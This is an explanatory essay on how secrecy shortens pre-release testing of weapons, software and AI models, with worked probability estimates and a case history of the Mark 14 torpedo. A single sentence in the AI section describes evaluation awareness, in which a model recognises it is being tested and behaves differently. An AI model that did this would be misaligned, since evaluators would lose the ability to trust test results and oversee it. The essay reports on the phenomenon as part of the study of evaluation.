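# How secrecy shortens or replaces real-world testing before release

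## What counts as real-world testing, and what exactly is kept secret?

Real-world testing means trying a finished or nearly finished system in the conditions and with the kinds of people it will encounter in use. Secrecy makes this hard because the people best placed to find faults are often not allowed to know the product exists. Developers of secret weapons, consumer devices and AI models have often tested with fewer people, for less time, or only in laboratories and simulations.

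Users find faults that designers miss even where nobody is hiding anything. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines the early use of two machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected solder paste on circuit boards, and the other, a robot arm with a camera, placed components on the boards. Factory users ran into 27 problems serious enough to merit repair. Of these, 22 surprised both users and developers, and factory staff were the first to notice all 22. For instance, the robot arm's camera had worked in the laboratory on green sample boards from the factory, but then failed on light yellow ones. The factory staff knew that board colours varied but did not know that this would interest the developers, who did not think to ask.

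In 15 of the 22 cases, the fact that would have prevented the problem already existed in the factory while the designers were at work. A secretive developer might therefore catch some problems, such as the yellow boards, by asking users better questions without showing them the product. But in ten of those 15 cases, the designers already had the fact and did not see that it mattered until the machine failed. Catching those problems required running the machine in the factory or in a very faithful copy of one. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, likewise found that different settings offer different clues to a fault.

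### The ladder of tests

The least realistic level of testing is simulation, which uses a model of the conditions of use. In-house testing is next, and it involves only the developer's own staff or takes place only on its premises. The higher levels are trials by outsiders whom the developer picks, trials by ordinary users in ordinary conditions, and finally use after release. Each field has its own names for these levels, which correspond only roughly from one field to another.

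| Rung | Weapons | Medicines | Software | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Modelling and simulation | Computer and animal models | Simulated users and data | Fixed prompts, invented tasks |
| Laboratory and in-house trials | Developmental testing | Laboratory studies | Alpha test | Model testing, in-house red teaming |
| Chosen outsiders | Trials by government testers | Phases 1 and 2 | Closed beta test | Red teaming by outside evaluators |
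| Ordinary users and conditions | Operational test | Phase 3 | Open beta test | Field testing, limited release |
| After release | Use in service | Phase 4 | Customers' fault reports | Post-market monitoring |

For weapons, the law sets the important boundary between developmental and operational testing. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe developmental testing as running from single components and simulations to whole engineered systems. An operational test is a trial of a weapon under realistic combat conditions by what Title 10 of the U.S. Code calls "typical military users". Under Title 10, a major weapon system may not go beyond low-rate production until it has been through an operational test. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count, and the contractor's employees may not take part in running the test except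 in roles they would also fill when the weapon goes to war. In *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), the National Academies likewise held that simulation can help to plan and interpret an operational test but cannot replace one. Current guidance from the Department of Defense (2025) covers ways of validating simulations and combining them with data from physical experiments.

Drug developers test medicines on outsiders early. According to *Phases of an investigation* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, and researchers look at how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people, and Phase 4 studies follow approval.

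In software, two professional bodies disagree about what alpha and beta tests are. In the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, Electropedia, the developer carries out a *software alpha test* (2015) before any external release, and "in-house software trial" is a synonym. Its entry for *software beta test* (2015) describes real users doing actual work. In the ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2018), people from outside the development organisation run both, the alpha test in the developer's environment and the beta test at an external site. Comparing the definitions separates two things that real-world testing needs, the right people and the right conditions. A secretive developer can have either without the other, by bringing outsiders into its laboratory under a confidentiality agreement or by sending employees out into the world with a disguised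 prototype.

For AI, a pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. It may be run by the developer or by an outside evaluator, a person or body independent of the developer. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tried several levels of testing on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The testing had three levels: a fixed set of prompts (model testing), people trying to make the application break its rules (red teaming), and people using it for realistic tasks (field testing).

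NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the riskiest. A travel planner's score rose from 0.72 on the fixed prompts to 2.36 in field testing, while a meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 2.80. Tests further from real use can therefore make an application look either safer or riskier than it does in field testing. The data are limited, since each task had only three to eight fixed prompts, and even the field testers were following instructions (plan a meal, plan a trip) rather than using the applications for their own purposes.

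Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Such testing does not count as putting the system on the market. Under Article 60, a company that tests a high-risk system this way outside a regulator's supervised scheme needs a plan that covers where the test takes place, on whom and for how long. A limited release comes close to this in practice, because people use the product for real, though the developer chooses who gets it first. Unlike a torpedo or a pill, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

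### Four kinds of secret

A developer or government may want to hide a product's existence, its workings, its flaws, or the tests it undergoes. It can keep one of these secret while making another public, and each kind of secrecy hinders different tests.

States hide the existence of weapons from rival states, and firms hide coming products from competitors and the press. The US Air Force had its first F-117 stealth fighters ready for operations in October 1983, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993), but the Pentagon did not admit to the aircraft until November 1988. Until then, the Air Force flew it only at night because it was secret, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift* (1988), so it could not be tested in ordinary daylight conditions. Secrecy also limited the number of people who could contribute. The Air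 Force used compartmentation, which means giving each person only the secret information their job needs. Even the pilots recruited to fly the F-117 learned of their real mission one at a time, in one case a few months after joining the unit.

A product's workings can stay secret long after its existence is public. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 1990, tanker crews refuelling F-117s on their way to the Persian Gulf still did not have the aircraft's refuelling data. Such crews can fly alongside an aircraft, but they cannot check its figures or design a trial around them. To keep similar secrets from rivals, an AI developer may give outside evaluators only black-box access, which lets them query a model and read its answers, and refuse white-box access, which would let them inspect and alter its internals. One technical way around this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a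 processor that runs a computation without showing its contents to the machine's operator.

Governments and firms hide flaws from anyone who might exploit them, and firms sometimes hide them from customers too. In software, they usually do this through an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Flaws related to weapons may be kept secret with no end date. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the US nuclear stockpile, tested whether people could misuse Anthropic's AI model Claude to help develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Outsiders cannot repeat or build on results they have not seen. Anthropic said it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so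 that they could run their own tests.

Evaluators hide their tests from developers because a developer who knows the questions may, even unintentionally, build a product that passes them but does little else well. Sometimes the questions also contain dangerous information. After the red teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. The NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. They used real conversations only once it was running on live traffic.

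### Causes that look like secrecy

Testing is often thin for reasons unrelated to secrecy, and cost is the most common other explanation. The designers of the component-placing robot in von Hippel and Tyre's study tested it in the laboratory with adhesive tape instead of the solder paste used in the factory, because using solder would have meant following expensive rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid off the paste, which had never happened with tape. US law also allows the Secretary of Defense to waive live-fire tests, in which testers attack a system with real munitions, if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10*, a summary of the statute. In a passage reproduced on Wifcon, a website about government contracting, members of Congress worried that programmes were using unvalidated models "in lieu of real world testing",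 but did not mention secrecy.

Scarcity and deadlines are harder to separate from secrecy, because secret programmes tend to suffer from both. Lockheed delivered about eight F-117s a year, and the Air Force declared the unit ready when it had ten. There was no simulator or two-seat trainer, so the first pilots learned by flying the aircraft alone. The Air Force also began forming the unit and training its pilots before Lockheed had built their aircraft, an overlap it called "concurrency". Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed that haste to the intensifying cold war. Competition with the Soviet Union was thus a reason for both haste and secrecy, and either could explain why a test was skipped in those years. Competition puts AI companies in much the same position.

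Secrecy can even allow more time for testing. According to the same article, an advantage of the covert programme was that no officials or journalists were pressing the pilots to hurry or mocking them when they abandoned a take-off.

### When to blame secrecy

To say that secrecy caused a gap in testing, three things should hold:

1. The test was otherwise feasible. The developer had the money, the time and enough copies of the product to run it.
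2. A record shows that secrecy was the reason nobody ran it.
3. A fault later appeared that the test would probably have shown. (How probable depends on how many people test and for how long.)

The last condition is close to what software testers mean by an "escaped defect", which the ISTQB glossary defines as one missed by a level of testing that was supposed to find defects of its type. The condition excludes problems caused by changes made after release. For example, some months after the solder-inspecting machine went into use, engineers elsewhere in the factory thinned the plastic coating on the circuit boards, and the machine's laser began reading the metal underneath. No trial before release, however open, would have found that problem. Seven of the 22 surprises in von Hippel and Tyre's study arose from changes or new demands after the machines were installed.

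The F-117 meets two of the conditions. Daylight flights were evidently feasible, since they began soon after the announcement, and the reason they hadn't happened earlier is on record. But neither account of the aircraft mentions a fault that daylight flying revealed, and F-117s flew 1,300 missions in the 1991 Gulf War without a loss. The first production aircraft crashed on take-off in 1982 because of a mix-up in the pitch and yaw controls, but in-house checks should have caught that fault regardless of who else knew about the aircraft.

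The nuclear classifier comes closer. On the invented prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. On live traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. The test figures suggest why nobody expected these errors. With no false alarms, every error in the test was a missed harmful prompt, so if *p* is the share of harmful prompts, 0.052 × *p* = 0.038 and *p* is about 0.73. Only about one test prompt in four was harmless and could have produced a false alarm, whereas Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use.

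A trial on real conversations was feasible, since Anthropic soon ran the classifier on a percentage of its traffic. The company says it used invented prompts because of limits on sharing information. An earlier trial in a quieter month might still have missed the false alarms, which came when nuclear weapons were in the news. The false alarms did little harm, because a later step that reviewed flagged conversations together showed that the conversations were harmless. Some of the secrecy protected users' privacy rather than information about the product.

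This standard will miss some true cases because it depends on records, which secret programmes withhold, and because a test that nobody ran leaves no results to compare. It can also accept false cases, when an official cites secrecy to hide a shortage of money or the fear of a bad result. Documents written before a failure therefore deserve more weight than explanations given afterwards.

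## How much less can a small secret test find?

Whether a longer or more open test would have caught a fault is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a fault appears in a share *p* of sessions, a session being one use of the product, and that no session affects another. Each session then goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* sessions all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is what remains:

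1 − (1 − p)^n

Butler and Finelli (1993) derived this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for software that controls aircraft and reactors, treating each input as a trial. When *p* is small and *n* is large, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−pn), which is easier to work with.

Suppose a fault appears in one session in 10,000. If 40 employees use the product 50 times each, they run 2,000 sessions and have about an 18% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Testing with 1,000 outsiders at the same rate would produce 50,000 sessions and raise that chance to over 99%. If the product were released with the fault and had a million sessions a day, the fault would appear about 100 times on the first day.

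The gap between these two tests depends on how rare the fault is. Both will almost certainly catch a fault that occurs in one session in 100, and both will probably miss one that occurs in one session in a million, since even the larger test has only a 5% chance of catching it. Secrecy reduces the chance of detection most for faults that occur in around one session in 15,000.

### What a clean test proves

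A developer usually does not know *p* and has only a test in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three says that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance.

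Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when many were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%. Likewise, 2,000 sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to one session in 667, 15 times the rate in the example above.

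Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result in a different way. If an observer starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing, the observer should put the chance of a further *t* hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50%. By the same reasoning, a product that has passed 2,000 sessions has about a 0.2% chance of getting through its first million.

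An observer can be more confident if they had good reason to trust the product before the test, for instance because it differs little from one that has worked for years. But most of that confidence comes from the earlier product, not the test. Littlewood and Strigini add that the risk of unforeseen behaviour is generally thought to be higher the more novel a design is, and secret products are often new designs.

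Some reliability requirements are too strict for any test to verify, whether secret or open. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

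Software developers can raise *n* without bringing in outside testers by running sessions automatically and faster than in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a system that handles one input a month, this could allow testing against even their one-in-a-billion requirement in 16 days. It makes no difference for a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Testers can also learn more from each trial. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. They estimate the probability that each query will make the model misbehave, which is often small but above zero, instead of checking once whether it does. They then use the ten most dangerous queries in the test to fit a line for how the highest probabilities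 grow with the number of queries, and extend it. Working from 900 queries, they predicted the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

This could help a secretive developer a good deal, but the method assumes the test queries resemble the ones users will send. Jones and colleagues suggest using data from a beta test as a partial remedy, which a developer who is keeping the model secret may not have.

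### Why in-house results look too good

The 18% in the first example is probably too high, because it treats the 40 employees' 2,000 sessions as if each came from a randomly chosen member of the public. Suppose the fault still appears in one session in 10,000 on average, but it affects one user in 10,000 every time, perhaps because of a rare phone setting, and never affects anyone else. The chance of including such a user then depends only on the number of testers, however often they use the product. It is 0.4% for the 40 employees and nearly 10% for the 1,000 outsiders.

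Employees also tend to resemble one another. They may live in the same city, own recent equipment and know how the designers meant the product to work. If a fault appears only with people or conditions absent from the test, *p* is zero in the test, and so is the chance of finding the fault, however large *n* is. The robot camera in von Hippel and Tyre's study could have inspected green circuit boards for years without anyone discovering that it failed on yellow ones. The rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate would have fallen with each green board, but that bound applies only to conditions like those tested.

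In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) worked out the effect of testing only part of a large program. If a team runs *t* tests on one tenth of the program and fixes what it finds, that tenth becomes as reliable as 10*t* tests spread over the whole program would have made it. The team sees a low failure rate, while the other nine tenths are as faulty as before. The three researchers also report that, in their experience of software development, a team soon finds few new bugs, and the next tester then often finds several important ones quite quickly.

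*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared the security flaws that staff and outsiders reported in two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome). In both browsers, the two groups' reports differed significantly in the type of flaw, its severity and the part of the browser it affected. Chromium had 25,358 valid reports, about half from outsiders. Staff most often reported code that reads or writes beyond its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already freed.

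Some of this difference may come from where people looked. Versions already in public use accounted for 79% of the outsiders' Chromium reports but only 50% of the staff's. Staff might also have eventually found the flaws that outsiders reported, but the comparison still makes it hard to treat an outside session as just one more in-house session.

*More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) describes an experiment that separates the number of people from the hours they work. Among 130 students testing software by hand, groups of five with two hours per person found 71% more defects than a single student who spent 9.9 hours. The students were presumably more alike than the public is, so even fairly similar people notice different things.

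Extra testers find some of the same defects, though. In an earlier experiment that Mäntylä and Itkonen review, one tester found 56.5% of the defects on average and two found 73.0%. If the second tester had also found 56.5% of the defects the first one missed, the pair would have found 81%. The second actually found about 38% of them, probably because some defects are hard for everyone to find.

The overlap may matter less in large products. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. Each researcher found a limited number of flaws in any one programme, but programmes with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many flaws reported. (Popular programmes may also have had more flaws to find, so the extra researchers do not necessarily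 deserve all the credit.)

In-house testers are more skilled than ordinary users. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite evidence that one specialist finds as many usability problems as three novices. At that rate, 2,000 sessions by specialists would find as much as 6,000 by ordinary users, and the chance of catching the fault in the first example would rise from 18% to about 45%. Specialists can also test conditions that their laboratory normally lacks, but only the ones somebody thinks of.

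Simulation has the same weakness. It can produce unexpected results by combining things its makers put into it, but it can't show the effects of anything they left out. Littlewood and Strigini note that mathematical models of a program typically assume it moves between its parts as the designer planned. Such models leave out errors in which the program goes somewhere unplanned, and anything missing from the specification.

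Newer simulations imitate the testers themselves. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (2026) describes nine AI personas, based on about 23,000 test reports by more than 1,100 people. A company could run these personas without telling anyone about its product, and their behaviour might well be more varied than that of its staff. But the personas differ in only three dimensions of behaviour, so they still can't find faults that depend on anything else, such as a tester's eyesight or the weather.

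Human testers can also miss problems if they all look for the same kind. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, compared conversations from three red-teaming efforts with conversations that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Two groups of topics (advice and recommendations, and software and image analysis) made up 44% of the flagged conversations but under 1% of the red-team conversations. The red teams were looking for serious harms, so this is not evidence that they did their job badly.

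A tester may also encounter a fault and not recognise it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a finding that members of a stereotyped group rated the same AI conversation as more harmful than other people did. A team without such members would have recorded a milder problem, or perhaps none.

### Adding the cost of a leak

By the argument so far, a developer should invite as many outsiders as it can, but each of them might leak the secret. If each tester leaks with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* testers leaks is 1 − (1 − q)^n, by the same reasoning as before. This is about 1 − e^(−bn), where *b*, the leak rate per tester, is nearly equal to *q* when *q* is small.

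Let *D* be the cost of a fault that reaches users, *L* the cost of a leak, and *a* the rate at which each tester detects the fault. (If the developer isn't sure that the fault exists, *D* is its cost multiplied by the chance that it does.) The expected cost of a test with *n* testers is

D·e^(−an) + L·(1 − e^(−bn))

As testers join, the expected cost of a missed fault falls and the expected cost of a leak rises. The total is lowest when one more tester would save exactly as much as he or she would cost, that is, when aD·e^(−an) = bL·e^(−bn). Solving for *n* gives

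n = ln(aD/bL) / (a − b)

This holds if *a* is greater than *b* and *aD* is greater than *bL*. If *a* is greater than *b* but *aD* is no greater than *bL*, even the first tester costs more than he or she saves.

In the running example, each tester runs 50 sessions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the fault, so *a* = 0.005. Let *b* = 0.001, or about one leak for every thousand testers. The best number of testers is then ln(5D/L)/0.004. These numbers are made up for illustration.

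| Cost of a missed fault | Best number of testers | Chance of missing the fault | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = L/5 or less | None | 100% | 0% |
| D = L | About 400 | 13% | 33% |
| D = 10L | About 980 | Under 1% | 62% |

So a developer can be right to test without any outsiders when leaks do a lot of harm and faults do little. When faults do a lot of harm, it should invite so many people that a leak becomes more likely than not. The best number of testers rises slowly, by about 576 for each tenfold increase in *D* relative to *L*. Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl, in *How many individuals to use in a QA task*, had earlier calculated the best number under a limit on total effort instead of a risk of leaks. Their answer also varied, depending on how hard each defect was to detect and how much effort was available.

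Some evidence exists on how often people leak, but it doesn't come from product tests. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to about 250 in a million per person per year. For a year-long test with *D* = *L*, using his highest rate would raise the best number of testers from 400 to about 630.

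Real tests could easily leak more than that. Grimes deliberately counted too many insiders, which makes each one look less likely to leak. Most were also government employees who could lose their careers, whereas a volunteer might show a new phone to a friend without much thought.

### Safer access and shorter tests

A developer can lower *b* by giving outsiders safer access, for example in a supervised room or through a system that lets them use the product without copying it. If this cuts *b* from 0.001 to 0.0002, then when *D* = *L* the best number of testers rises from 400 to about 670 and the expected cost falls from 0.47*L* to 0.16*L*. Outside testing also becomes worthwhile for less costly faults, down to *D* = *L*/25 instead of *L*/5.

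However, the restrictions must not hamper the testers too much. If people in the supervised room manage only 10 sessions each instead of 50, *a* also falls to a fifth, and the developer needs about 2,000 testers to get the result it previously got from 400, with the same 33% chance of a leak. Security helps only if it raises the ratio of *a* to *b*. Reducing both in the same proportion just makes the test more expensive to run.

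Running a test for longer has a similar effect. In Grimes's model, the risk of exposure grows with both the number of people who know a secret and how long they have known it. If those people were testers, each extra day would add about the same risk, but they would probably find less in the later days. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries came fastest just after a bug bounty programme opened and then slowed.

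Suppose the test in the table lasted ten days and the developer extends it to twenty. The leak rate per tester doubles to 0.002, but the detection rate rises only from 0.005 to 0.006, because the testers have already tried most of what occurs to them. When *D* = *L*, the best number of testers falls from 400 to about 275, and the expected cost rises from 0.47*L* to 0.62*L*. The developer would do better to run a short test with many people. But a short test cannot find faults that take longer to develop, such as a battery that swells after a year. This is another case where *p* = 0, however many testers there are.

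### Attackers, repairs and harm to others

The model assumes that faults occur by accident at a steady rate. Attackers look for them on purpose, so a flaw that ordinary users would meet once in ten million sessions may be exploited within a week of release. Attackers also seem to favor different flaws from the ones outsiders report. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had exploited, and 71% of these were high severity, compared with 45% of the flaws that outsiders reported. The figures are rough because there are so few cases, but they suggest that even a large open test is an imperfect guide to what an attacker will find.

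The model also leaves out repairs after release. If a developer can fix a fault soon after the first complaint, *D* is smaller and a small test is easier to justify. This applies more to browsers than to torpedoes, but even browser repairs can be slow. Atefi and colleagues found that flaws in public versions of Chromium took an average of 81 days to fix, compared with 12 days for flaws in development versions. In Firefox, the averages were 74 days for public versions and 103 days for development versions.

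The most important omission is harm to people other than the developer. A firm deciding how many testers to invite will naturally count its own losses, such as refunds, lawsuits and lost sales, but users and bystanders may lose much more. Suppose a missed fault would cost the firm *L*/5 and everyone else four times as much. Based on its own losses alone, the firm would do best to invite no outsiders, but counting everyone's losses raises *D* to *L* and makes the best number of testers about 400.

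Such a firm can test too little even when its manager is honest, has good data and calculates correctly. Laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause would move *D* closer to its full value, and so would customers who can tell which products were properly tested. Secrecy weakens both, because people outside the firm may never learn which tests it skipped.

Society's loss from a leak can also differ from *L*, the firm's own loss. If a leak only helps a competitor catch up, the competitor and its customers gain part of what the firm loses. Society then loses less than *L*, which further strengthens the case for outside testing. If the leak would tell people how to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on others, and the firm may be guarding its secret too loosely.

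## Did secrecy cause the American torpedo failures of 1941 to 1943?

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its newest submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, had three serious faults. It ran too deep, its secret magnetic exploder was unreliable, and its ordinary contact exploder often failed on a direct hit. The Navy took 21 months to find and correct all three. Secrecy largely explains why nobody had dealt with the magnetic exploder's unreliability before the war, but it does little to explain the other two faults.

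### The exploder and its dummy

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance developed the torpedo and the exploder at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. *Torpedoes* (Rowland and Boyd, 1953), a chapter of the Bureau's official history, dates the exploder project to June 1922. Warships were then gaining extra side protection, so the Bureau wanted a torpedo that would explode beneath the hull, where there was no armour. Enos, a Navy captain who later worked on the Mark 48 torpedo, estimates that one such explosion could sink a large ship that might otherwise require three or four hits.

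A steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field. The exploder, later named the Mark 6, contained a coil of wire around a magnetic rod, and the change in the field near a ship produced a small voltage in the coil. This voltage triggered an electronic tube, which sent current to a solenoid (Blazich 2021, U.S. Naval Institute). The solenoid moved levers that displaced a metal ring, which released a spring that drove the firing pins. A collision was supposed to displace the same ring, so the Mark 6 could also work as a contact exploder.

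Milford (1996), in the Naval Submarine League's *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, suspects that secrecy led to this roundabout design. Because the magnetic part only tripped a mechanical exploder, the Bureau could leave it out and issue the rest to the fleet as the Mark 5. Sailors trained with the Mark 5 and did not know that the complete exploder, the Mark 6, existed. At Newport a selected group assembled and tested the Mark 6 in seclusion, and even the men working on it had only a vague idea of what it was for. According to Gundersen (1998), in *The History of the Naval Torpedo Tracking Ranges at Keyport*, the fleet did not train with the Mark 6, and the Bureau kept the manuals locked away.

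The Bureau feared that an enemy who knew of the exploder would develop countermeasures or redesign its hulls. But Britain, Germany and Italy all had their own magnetic exploders before the war, and Japan had none only because its navy thought they were unworkable.

### Two live shots

On 26 May 1926, the Newport station fired two torpedoes with live warheads and magnetic exploders at an obsolete submarine, the L-8. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the submarine in two. (Rowland and Boyd give the date as 8 May and mention only a successful first shot, but a photograph caption in the Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test* gives 26 May, as Blazich does.) The Navy did not destroy another target with a magnetic exploder until the war.

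One success in two shots gives almost no information about how often the exploder worked. The 95% interval for its success rate, *p*, runs from about 1% to 99%. These limits are the values of *p* at which the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)², and the chance of at least one failure, 1 − p², each fall to 2.5%.

The Navy later collected more data without live warheads. The cruiser Indianapolis fired about a hundred trial shots within ten degrees of the equator, using torpedoes with instruments in their heads. An electric eye photographed the ship overhead, and the exploder set off a little guncotton. These trials count against Enos's statement that the Navy never tested the exploder where the earth's magnetic field was very different from that at home. Still, most of the testing was in one magnetic latitude. Rowland and Boyd add that no trial could exactly reproduce the age, storage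 and handling of exploders in the fleet, or the variety of targets.

### Three faults, one behind another

The depth fault was found first. A torpedo's depth is measured from the water pressure, but water flowing past a fast torpedo changes the pressure on its skin. The Mark 14's designers had put the sensor near the tail, where the flow lowers the pressure, so the depth reading was too shallow and the torpedo steered deeper. By Milford's figures, the extra pressure at the nose of a torpedo moving at 45 knots equals that of 88 feet of seawater, so an error a tenth of that size would put the torpedo almost nine feet off its intended depth.

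Newport checked depth with a recorder that, like the torpedo's depth control, measured water pressure. The flow past a moving torpedo lowered the pressure at both instruments by nearly the same amount, so their readings agreed. The recorder also passed tank tests, because still water did not distort its reading. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as a further check, but when the nets and the recorder disagreed, it discounted the nets because they did not hang straight. Warheads made the depth error worse because they were heavier than the liquid-filled heads used in practice shots.

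Fleet exercises did not expose the fault either. To avoid damage, crews set practice torpedoes to run under the target, and nobody measured how far under it they ran. In 1938 a destroyer command off California saw many of its torpedoes surface with mud on their heads after running in 90 feet of water. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance or rough handling.

The first war patrols brought many complaints about torpedoes. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, the new commander of submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had the submarine Skipjack fire three torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia. According to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet made holes at 25 and 18 feet, and the third, set at zero, made one at 11 feet. The Bureau disputed the method, but after running its own tests it told the fleet on 1 August that the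 Mark 14 ran ten feet too deep. Cox's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017) notes that Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes by the time of Lockwood's tests.

Before crews corrected for the depth error, many torpedoes passed too far below the target for the magnetic exploder to respond. The Bureau made this worse early in 1942 by advising crews to aim ten feet below the keel, which with the depth error meant about twenty. When crews then set their torpedoes ten feet shallower, many began to explode too early. The torpedoes now entered a ship's magnetic field from the side, and some exploded as much as 50 feet from the hull.

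Latitude also affected the exploder, which responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. Where the earth's field is steeply inclined, as at Newport, these changes are sharpest almost directly under the keel. Nearer the equator, where American submarines did much of their fighting, the changes are more gradual and peak further from the keel.

Submariners thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau's estimate was no more than 2%. It was hard to tell, because an early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope. In April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three aircraft carriers and its crew heard seven explosions. All seven had come too soon, and they did only light damage. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to disable the magnetic feature on 24 June 1943. (Rowland and Boyd put the order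 a month later.)

Crews now depended on the contact exploder, and duds became much more obvious. In July the submarine Tinosa found one of Japan's largest tankers unescorted. Invention & Technology reports that Tinosa's first six torpedoes, fired from poor angles, stopped the tanker. The captain then moved to an ideal position, square to the hull and 875 yards away, and fired nine more, none of which exploded.

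Lockwood, by then in command at Pearl Harbor, had a crew fire live torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii, and the third was a dud. Officers then dropped dummy warheads 90 feet from a crane onto a steel plate, which they hit at about 45 knots, close to the Mark 14's top speed. Seven out of ten exploders failed. Fewer failed when the officers tilted the plate to imitate a glancing hit. The same mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but at 46.3 knots the forces in a square hit were almost twice as great, enough to bend the firing pins' guides. Lighter parts solved the problem, and the first corrected torpedoes left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943.

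| Fault | Established | Why it had stayed hidden | Test that would have shown it | Was the part secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran ten feet too deep | June to August 1942 | The recorder had the same error | Torpedoes of full weight fired through a net | No |
| Magnetic exploder fired early or not at all | August 1942 to June 1943 | Torpedoes ran too deep to set it off | Many practice shots under ships, by ordinary crews in different waters | Yes |
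| Contact exploder failed on square hits | July to September 1943 | Torpedoes ran under the target or exploded before reaching it | Dummy warheads dropped on a steel plate | No, the Mark 5 had it too |

### Which fault can secrecy explain?

Secrecy can be blamed for a failure if a test was feasible, the record shows that secrecy prevented it, and the test would probably have revealed the later fault. The magnetic exploder comes close to meeting all three conditions. Crews were already firing practice torpedoes under ships, which is how the exploder was designed to be used, and Rowland and Boyd point out that these shots would have provided many tests. The practice heads could have carried instruments, as they did in the Indianapolis tests, so no ship or torpedo had to be destroyed. The main extra expense would have been the exploders, which cost about $1,000 each in the first production run.

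The historical record is also good. The Bureau's reasons come from a history written after the war, but the Mark 5 is prewar evidence, because the Bureau issued it as a dummy to keep the fleet from learning about the real exploder. Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, relaxed the policy in 1941 because he thought the fleet's familiarity with the exploder mattered more than keeping it secret. That summer the Bureau began training selected officers and issued a limited number of exploders, but it was too late for the fleet to try them out before the war.

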